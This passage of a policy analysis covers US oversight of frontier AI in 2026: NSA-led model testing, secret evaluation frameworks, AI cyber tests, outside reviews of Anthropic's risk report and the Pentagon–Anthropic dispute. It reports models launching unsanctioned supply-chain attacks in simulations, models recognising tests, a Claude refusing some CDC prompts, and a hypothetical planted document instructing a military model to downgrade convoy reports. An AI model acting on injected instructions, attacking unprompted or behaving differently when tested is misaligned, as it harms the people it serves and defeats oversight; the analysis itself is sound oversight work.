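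Reporting some faults would still reveal the agency's mission. For example, a report that a translation model fails on one rare dialect could reveal whose calls the agency was intercepting. The agency could instead report that the model performs poorly on languages with little written material. This would help the developer less but would still prompt more testing. A developer that supplies classified systems may also have employees with clearances, who could receive a fuller account.

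The hardest case is a fault that an intelligence agency wants to use. If a foreign official relied on the same commercial model as an American hospital, the NSA might find a hidden instruction that made the model reveal the official's documents. Reporting the fault would protect the hospital's patients but end the NSA's access to the documents. The NSA faced the same kind of choice with EternalBlue. At present, the agency that benefits from keeping such a fault secret may be the only one that knows about it. The existing review board could decide whether to report these faults if the White House extended the board's charter to AI models and let CAISI take part.

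## Who tests the most capable models

Until June 2026, the federal government's main tester of frontier models was a civilian office that could examine a new model but could not stop its release. Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA the leading role. The NSA has no formal authority to stop a release either, but the administration has stopped several. Outsiders can now see less of the testing than before.

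### The civilian agreements

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, which signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, each company was to give NIST access to its major new models before and after public release. The agreements did not provide for publishing the results, and they did not include every frontier developer. They produced evidence but did not amount to safety assurance, because NIST had no authority to reject a model and a company could release one despite an unfavorable finding.

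After the Trump administration renamed it CAISI, the institute continued to test models and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Many observers had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. In May 2026 it expanded its agreements with industry. Chris Fall had just become director after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job after four days.

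A month later, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. Some people in the administration complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. It evidently still matters to developers, since the companies that warned the NSA about their progress on encryption also warned CAISI. It is unclear whether the pause has ended.

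In July, NIST opened another civilian route for testing models, a platform called AI Technology Evaluation that uses exclusive data to grade them in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Because the data is exclusive, developers should find it harder to train a model to the test. But the platform grades how well models perform rather than testing for the harm they could do, and it does not seem designed to replace CAISI's pre-release tests.

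### The order, step by step

The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) takes a model through five steps.

| Step | Who decides | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of cyber capabilities | The Treasury, the Defense Department through the NSA, and Homeland Security through CISA | Only that it exists, because the process is classified |
| Designation as a covered frontier model | The director of the NSA | Nothing that the order requires |
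| Government access for up to 30 days | The developer, which can refuse | Whatever the developer announces |
| Early access for "trusted partners" | The developer and the government together | No criteria in the order |
| Release | The developer | The model itself |

Trusted partners are organisations that receive a covered model early. The order links them to the security of critical infrastructure, so an electricity company might use the model to find security flaws in its own network before criminals get access to the same model.

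The order is ambiguous about how much the NSA's director decides. It tells three departments to set the threshold for designation, then reserves "such a determination" for the director. That phrase could refer to the threshold, to the decision about each model, or to both. The director must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science and technology assistant and the director of CISA. The director does not have to consult NIST, the government's most experienced civilian tester, so NIST has no guaranteed say in which models are designated. The three departments do have to consult NIST when they design the benchmark and the voluntary framework.

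The threshold and the benchmark are both classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and developers learn of the threshold only "as appropriate". In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Christopher Koopman objected that companies cannot contest a designation: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." A company that declines does not share its model before release, and the order contains no penalty for declining. Under Section 3(c), the order also cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service lists three ways models could escape proper testing: a major developer might refuse to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short.

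### When the 30 days run

Accounts differ on when the government's access begins. The order allows access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Breaking Defense describes the period as 30 days before publication, and Gizmodo as up to 30 days before wider release. The Congressional Research Service follows the order's wording.

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 September and to everyone else on 1 November. Under the order's wording, the government could start testing on 2 August. If the period were counted back from public release, testing might not start until 2 October, a month after the banks had received the model. There was a similar gap with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which went to selected organisations about two months before the public version was released.

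The framework officials wrote under the order may use the later date. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) refers to a 30-day government review before release and reports that officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. The framework is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it departs from the order.

Thirty days is also a maximum. An earlier draft allowed 90, and Trump refused to sign it, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to that draft, welcomed the change because developers could now take part "without delaying new model releases". Companies are more likely to join a voluntary scheme if it does not delay their releases. But the shorter period also means that testers may report a serious fault in the week before a launch, when fixing it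 is most expensive.

### Suspension and an unpublished framework

Later in June, without relying on the order, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic that effectively took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). A company that is barred from supplying foreigners but cannot reliably tell which of its users are foreign may have to withdraw a model from everyone. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before the company could offer them again.

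The government can therefore reject a model, a power NIST never had under its agreements. This is only a partial gain for safety assurance, because Anthropic had no published standard to meet, and outsiders cannot tell what evidence led to the suspension or what satisfied the officials who lifted it. Published criteria would make it easier to rule out Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department as an influence on the decision.

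The threat of suspension also changes developers' incentives in voluntary testing. A developer may be more willing to share a model if it knows the government can withdraw it later anyway, but less willing to look for or record results that could trigger a withdrawal. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension affects companies' compliance. Companies did cooperate in the weeks that followed. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to officials before release.

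The framework was due on 1 August. An official confirmed two days later that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August, White House staff briefed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement "de facto" licensing. As of early December, it still does not appear to be public.

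The framework is known only through leaks. Sources told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the government's review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

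The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. A practical argument for leaving them out is that the government can test an open model after release without asking permission, and no official can recall the copies. But the best reason to test an open model before release is also that it can't be recalled, whereas a closed model can be withdrawn, as Anthropic's were.

Some of the strongest objections to keeping the framework private come from people who otherwise disagree about AI policy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Cato Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, complained that outsiders wouldn't know which companies were covered, what criteria the testers used or who the trusted partners were. Smaller developers object on commercial grounds. *Washington is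 keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so the need to protect test questions does not explain why the framework's rules on confidentiality, storage and eligibility are private. The White House has not explained why they are.

The NSA's role has grown. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to every model, but he did not say which companies were taking part, Defense One reports. In December VandeHei compared the agency's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If he is right, it has gone well beyond a voluntary framework.

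Jay Clayton's AI task force could change these arrangements. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Trump announced the task force on 4 October, so its report should arrive around the start of February 2027. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which has the leading role in the system he will be reviewing.

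### A threshold for hacking alone

The order's benchmark measures a model's skill at attacking computers, but not whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, or the risk of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct it. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as part of a broader shift from AI safety towards AI security. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* similarly argues that the framework, as far as the leaks reveal it, does not seem to address many core AI safety concerns.

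A defender of the order could answer that hacking skill only determines which models the order covers. The models best at hacking tend to be the most capable overall, so a cyber threshold should catch most models that are dangerous in other ways. The order does not limit the government to cyber tests once it has access, although the terms of access may restrict what officials do with a model. The leaked definition also refers to "national security risks", a phrase broad enough to include biology.

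This answer works fairly well for large general-purpose models but fails for specialised ones. A model trained on genetic sequences might be useful for designing a virus but very poor at breaking into a network, and the NSA would then have no reason to designate it.

Loss of control is harder to assess with capability tests, because it also depends on what a model is inclined to do. In September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that the victim gets from someone else. A benchmark that tells a model to break in and records whether it succeeds cannot detect a tendency to attack without being asked, because a model with that tendency could score the same as one without it.

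The timing of the government's access is also a problem. A developer's staff may use a model for months before release and give it access to the company's code and computers. If officials see the model only near the end of that period, they will have missed the time when a loss of control inside the company would matter most. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* examined this kind of risk in a pilot study of AI agents used at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February to March 2026.

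METR has also examined how much AI is speeding up AI research, which could shorten the time available for testing each new model. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. A cyber benchmark might record the resulting increase in hacking skill, but it would not show what caused it.

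So these risks do get tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment and has thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and CAISI could test for any of them. But the order does not require anyone in government to test for them. For loss of control in particular, much of the outside testing depends on whether a developer is willing to invite a private evaluator and on the terms the developer sets.

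### Setting the standard and checking against it

Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that this concentrates authority without outside validation, so nobody with the right expertise can catch mistakes.

The mistakes could be ordinary. For example, if the threshold were success in 60% of attempted attacks and a fault in the testing software made a third of the attempts crash, a model that would otherwise succeed 75% of the time would score 50% and escape designation. An NSA engineer might notice the crashes, but no one outside the agency could.

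Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres, non-profit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. The candidates include a MITRE centre for national security engineering, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure facilities and technical staff. The Defense Department would designate qualified centres as assessors, but cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. This is roughly how FedRAMP works for cloud services, where an outside assessor examines the product and the government authorises it.

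These centres would be independent of AI companies, because their contracts restrict outside work and they do not depend on developers' money. They would be much less independent of the NSA, because it belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. Liu counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, and they do help with speed and clearances. But a centre that hopes to renew a Defense Department contract has some reason not to say that the NSA's threshold is wrong. Requiring the assessor to send its findings to NIST as well would reduce that pressure.

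An additional assessor would also take up time in a review that lasts at most 30 days. Liu thinks the extra time is manageable. The assessor could limit it by checking the benchmark thoroughly once, before any model arrives, and then rechecking only a sample of results.

Under the second part of the proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for selecting trusted partners based on what an organisation does. The criteria might admit, for instance, operators of regional power grids whose staff can use the model safely. This seems the easier reform, since publishing the criteria would not reveal any test questions, and it would address some of the smaller companies' complaints about favouritism.

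The British institute designs and runs its own tests, but it publishes a good deal about both activities, so other people can look for its mistakes. This offers some protection without separating the two roles. Combining them is riskier when the work is classified.

### A published test of hacking ability

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute released results for a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the builders worked out how an attacker might approach the network and had its security design reviewed. They did not deliberately plant a way in. In many hacking exercises the designers leave a flaw for the model to find, so success shows only that the model can find the kinds of flaws they had thought of. In Zero Energy the model had to find its own way in, without human help.

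The test compared two new OpenAI models with an older one:

- GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts.
- GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the 11 attempts it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the 12th, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).
- GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison model, failed every time.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The median cost was $168.

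Twelve attempts are a small sample, but a reader can work out how much they prove. If a model's true success rate were *p*, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be

*p*¹².

This is about 5% when *p* is 0.78, so it is reasonable to conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra would break into this network more than three-quarters of the time.

It is less certain how far the result applies to other networks. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test does not measure what an ordinary customer could do. Switching them off is still the right way to measure capability, because a thief who stole a model could do the same. No security team was watching the network, whereas a real company might have noticed the intruder within five hours. A set-up error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, which may have made the task easier.

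The institute disclosed that error, so anyone who relies on the result can account for it. The same error in the NSA's benchmark might lead the agency to designate a model that did not qualify, and the developer could not find out why.

Publication also lets readers compare one tester's findings with another's. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, used real software and hardware instead of a simulated network. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category. Both testers found a sharp improvement, but Irregular's results also show a limit to the model's abilities, which the other tester's 12 successes out of 12 could not.

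Earlier results give a sense of how quickly models are improving. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a previous 32-step simulation by the AI Security Institute. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. By December, newer models were reliably breaking into a network that its designers had tried to secure.

These figures are useful to defenders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The figures seem much less useful to attackers, because success rates and costs alone show that a model can break in but not how to do it.

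Companies have also published thresholds. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. The British institute judged that its results supported this rating for both Astra models. Readers can compare those results with OpenAI's definition and disagree, but only people with a clearance can check results against the NSA's threshold.

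The NSA still has good reasons to keep parts of its work secret. It may test models against copies of real military networks, or with flaws that only it knows about. A published test can also become less useful once developers train their models on it. These reasons justify withholding test questions, targets and attack methods, but not a success rate or the number of models that the NSA has designated.

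The administration's own handling of the encryption discoveries is an example of partial disclosure. Officials and companies kept the discoveries private for months. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The White House publicized the statement, and the NSA had already issued guidance for companies. Delay made sense because officials feared that China might steal the research, but people eventually had to know enough to replace the affected encryption.

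### Reviewing evidence that stays private

Instead of publishing its evidence, a developer can show it to an outsider who can publish a judgement. Anthropic did this with its August risk report, which it released with redactions. The report's case that misalignment poses little catastrophic risk rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic also acknowledges possible weaknesses, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual.

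METR had access to the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

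Examples withheld from the public version of the report led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the redacted version would therefore have been too optimistic. Jurkovic and colleagues could correct that impression without revealing the examples.

METR's review has limits as a template for government. The reviewers described it as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's own report without running tests. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. The reviewers made small changes in response to its comments and kept their conclusions. The review provided an outside check on Anthropic's evidence, but METR could not have stopped the company from using or releasing a model. The administration had the power to suspend Mythos 5, and it did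 so without public evidence.

METR got much more access for two assessments in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for assessing faster AI research, saying the details could help other developers advance. That is a commercial reason and possibly also a safety one, and readers cannot judge how much of the redaction each justified.

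But METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table describing, as far as possible, which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The NSA could do the same for covered frontier models by publishing its verdict on each and describing in general terms what it had withheld. Naming a designated model might tell thieves which one to steal, but developers already advertise their most capable models. OpenAI announced before releasing Astra that it could not rule out a Critical rating.

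## Who holds national security AI to account

Inspectors general, congressional committees, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board and the courts already oversee national security agencies. Most of them can only recommend changes, and some have lost people or independence since the start of 2025. All of them work best when there is already a rule to enforce.

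### Inspectors general

Inspectors general are internal watchdogs who report to both Congress and the head of their agency. They are well placed to examine classified AI systems because they have clearances and a legal right to their agency's records. They can also subpoena documents from contractors, but they cannot order an agency to stop using a system. The secretary of defense can block an audit by the department's own inspector general if it involves operational plans or intelligence and the secretary thinks national security requires it. The secretary must then explain the decision to Congress. An audit of targeting software could easily fall into this category.

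In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. Hegseth also cut the office that independently checks the department's weapons tests from 94 people to 46. That office is separate from the inspector general, but an auditor would want to start from evidence like its test reports.

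In 2020 the Defense Department's inspector general audited the security of several military AI projects and found that four parts of the department and two contractors had not consistently used basic protections such as strong passwords. The auditors could find this because the department had rules on passwords. It had no general rule on how often a model could be wrong, and an auditor has difficulty faulting an agency without a standard to judge it by. Inspectors general would therefore be a good way to enforce common requirements, but they are a poor substitute for them.

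### Congressional committees and GAO

The congressional armed services and intelligence committees can see classified programmes, subpoena witnesses, withhold funding and change the law. They have more power than any other overseer, but they have few technical staff and depend heavily on what agencies choose to tell them.

The law often requires an agency to notify Congress of a decision, but the notice can omit the most important information. When Hegseth excluded Anthropic from defence systems in March 2026, the law required him to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The required letters he sent to congressional committees did not describe any alternatives he had considered, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

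On 20 November 2026 Trump made it harder for the committees to get information from companies. Federal contractors must now tell the White House about any congressional request concerning their work or communications with the executive branch, and must withhold communications that officials consider privileged (Higham, 2026, *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*). A company that disobeys could lose its contracts, though the penalty is not automatic. For example, if an AI developer emailed the Defense Department about a dangerous fault in a model and a Senate committee later asked for the email, the White House could tell the developer to withhold it.

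Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and plan several investigations of the administration, so the committees may soon become more active. They can challenge a claim of privilege in court, but that could take months or years.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can sue an agency that withholds records, except records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, so at the NSA it relies mostly on cooperation. Its recommendations are not binding, but agencies have historically adopted about three-quarters of them. In 2022 GAO reported that the Defense Department had at least 685 AI projects, according to the department's own inventory. A year later it found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI.

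GAO has largely kept its capacity. In 2025, House appropriators proposed cutting its budget by about half, but Congress kept it roughly level. Gene Dodaro's fifteen-year term as head of GAO ended that December, and the president nominates his successor.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and reviews whether counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. It has a right to see classified records and interview officials. It cannot give agencies orders, and it must ask the attorney general to issue a subpoena to get evidence from a private company. Because it focuses on terrorism, it could examine AI that builds terrorist watch lists, but probably not AI that tracks a foreign navy.

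In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving one. The board needs three members to open a new investigation or issue a formal report. It held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism in the summer of 2024, but it does not appear to have published any measurements of how well an intelligence agency's AI works.

### Courts

Courts can order an agency to stop a practice or to produce its reasons. But they act only when someone sues, and people cannot sue over a secret system if they do not know it flagged them. The government can also ask a judge to keep state secrets out of a case, and excluding them sometimes ends the case.

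A company that loses government business knows it has been harmed and can afford lawyers. This helps explain why the most important court case so far about military AI came from a supplier, Anthropic, rather than from anyone affected by the AI's decisions.

### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the department use Claude in ways ordinary customers could not, including to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

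That autumn, the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's site for commercial models. The department demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he thought AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He said he based the proposals on knowledge of how the models fail and was not questioning the department's expertise in running operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

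The department objected to a private company having a say in lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led its negotiations, said Anthropic had told him that officials would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If so, this was a serious practical problem, because a crew defending a ship from drones cannot wait for a company's permission. The department also had an example of a model's limits interfering with government work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic resolved the problem and nothing suggested malice.

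In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes the department's case in broader terms, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that it creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

This is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, but it did much more than that.

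### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated the company as essential to it.

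Amodei refused on 26 February. The rest happened within a week:

- On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Defense Department and others to phase it out.
- About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.
- On 3 March he signed the formal designation, and Anthropic received notice the next day.
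- On 5 March the department's chief information officer told its organisations to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The dispute over military uses also affected civilian agencies that had no part in it. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it.

In a four-page memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, and that the department would be relying on a "black box" in the hands of a hostile company. He also cited the company's statements to the press as one reason its risk had increased. Yet on 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

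### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws. One allows the secretary of defense to exclude suppliers from national security systems, and Anthropic challenged its use in a federal district court in California. Under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, an excluded company has 60 days to petition the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

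The California court temporarily blocked the government's actions, and the government appealed in April, according to Law360's *Department Of War Appeals Injunction Over Anthropic Supply Chain Designation* (2026). The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It was reluctant to manage how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict, especially when the harm was financial and fell on one company.

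On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The law she applied covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose its AI supplier.

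On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 Act. The majority found "ample support" for the designation, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The judges had indicated their views in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice.

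Katsas was right to worry about unpredictability, and so was Anthropic, which gave much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. But if the government's concession to Lin is correct, replacing Claude with another company's model does not remove the danger. The department would still have to test the replacement and limit its use where it tested badly, as it could have done with Claude.

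Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its decision, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

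For now the designation under the 2018 Act stands, so the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain. Lin ruled against the designation under the other law and against the wider boycott.

The litigation had mixed results as oversight. Lin forced the government to produce its reasons and showed how weak they were. But her ruling came almost six months after the designation, and neither court had to decide whether Claude, or any model that replaced it, was safe for a particular military use.

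### Contracts in place of public rules

A company can agree on limits in a contract much faster than Congress can pass a law. Those limits can also reflect what the developer knows about its model's weaknesses.

But Anthropic could not enforce its limits technically or directly see how the department used Claude. The version for national security agencies scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitoring could not block anything. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic might never have found out. The limits fell well short of safety assurance because they relied on a promise that nobody outside the department could check.

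A supplier's limits also last only as long as the customer needs that supplier. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Some of these companies may have negotiated their own safeguards, but the department could move to suppliers with different terms without a public debate over whether AI was ready for autonomous weapons.

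Requiring only that a use be lawful leaves open who decides what the law permits. In Nguyen and Horowitz, Nguyen asks whether the developer, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should decide, and notes that the government's new policy does not settle the question. The people under surveillance are not parties to the contract, so they generally could not enforce it even if they knew its terms.

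Contracts work better for requirements that the government itself wants to enforce. The department could demand a maximum error rate, access for its own testers and prompt warning of any fault, and it would have a reason to check whether the supplier complied.

### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

In NSPM-11, Trump gave national security agencies two ways to control AI companies. The law firm Crowell & Moring quotes parts of both in its summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

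Agency heads must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, as far as the law permits. They can end a contract for default if the supplier broke its terms, and the supplier may then owe the government money. They can also end it for convenience, even if the supplier did nothing wrong, and the government then normally pays for work already done. A single refusal does not seem to count as a repeated pattern, but the White House did not say how many refusals would. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the order to affect companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

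The order could also promote safety. The memorandum's policies require AI to be reliable and controllable, so an agency could use the same power against a company that kept supplying faulty models.

Second, agencies must use contract terms to enforce the rule against modifying, disabling or degrading their AI systems without government approval. Without this rule, a company could switch off a planning tool during a battle because of a billing dispute, or install an update that changes how the tool ranks threats. The rule does not protect agencies from decisions by other parts of the government, such as the export controls that cut parts of the NSA off from Mythos 5.

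The rule is aimed at unwanted interference, but it also applies to repairs.

### A dangerous fault in a deployed model

Suppose a military headquarters uses a commercial model on a classified network to sort intelligence reports and flag the urgent ones. The developer discovers that the model sometimes follows instructions hidden in the text it reads. An enemy could plant a document telling the model to mark reports about a particular convoy as unimportant. The developer can withdraw the model from its ordinary customers the same day, but it has no access to the copy on the classified network.

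| Action | Who can take it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Report the fault | The developer | Immediately, though any deadline would depend on the contract |
| Stop using the model | The commander, the official who approved the system or the department's chief information officer | Immediately, but no public rule sets a deadline for deciding |
| Order several agencies to stop | CNSS, or the NSA's director in an emergency | Quickly for a security threat; the emergency power may not cover an ordinary error |
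| Add a filter or a human check | The headquarters and its contractors | Perhaps within days |
| Install a corrected model | The developer trains it, then the department tests and approves it | Probably weeks or more |

The last step is slow partly for technical reasons. According to evidence in Lin's court, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace an old Claude model because it cannot patch the old one like ordinary software. Cloud companies and the department then test the new model, partly by comparing its answers with those of people and earlier models, before the department approves it for operations. Skipping these tests would be risky because a new model that resists hidden instructions might be worse than the old one at recognising urgent reports.

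Some invented numbers show what the commander has to weigh. The model reads 2,000 reports a day, and the fault makes it miss one urgent report for every 10,000 it reads. If training takes 21 days and approval another 30, the expected number of misses before the replacement arrives is

2,000 × 51 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 10.

If tired analysts working without the model missed one for every 1,000 reports, they would miss about 102 over the same period. The commander might reasonably keep using the faulty model and have people recheck reports on the most important subjects.

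The calculation fails if an enemy learns of the fault, because the enemy can then choose which reports the model misses. The commander therefore needs to know what triggers the fault and how easily an outsider could discover it. The developer may know what triggers it but cannot see the military's prompts, so they have to share information to judge the danger.

The commander or another responsible official should make the final decision about a model with a dangerous fault, since the developer cannot know what else would go wrong if the model were suddenly withdrawn. But a contract could require the developer to report the fault within a day, and the department to restrict the model, suspend it or accept the risk in writing within two more days. The department could also keep an earlier, tested version ready as a replacement.

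The developer also needs to feel safe reporting problems. Under NSPM-11, warning the department should not count against a company, because reliable AI is one of the memorandum's aims. But part of Michael's case against Anthropic was that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during an active military operation. He later said this referred to a remark by one Anthropic executive to a software vendor. The court record does not establish whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Anthropic later told the department that it had no objection to the use. A developer that knows about this episode may delay reporting a suspected fault until it is certain.

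### What Congress is considering

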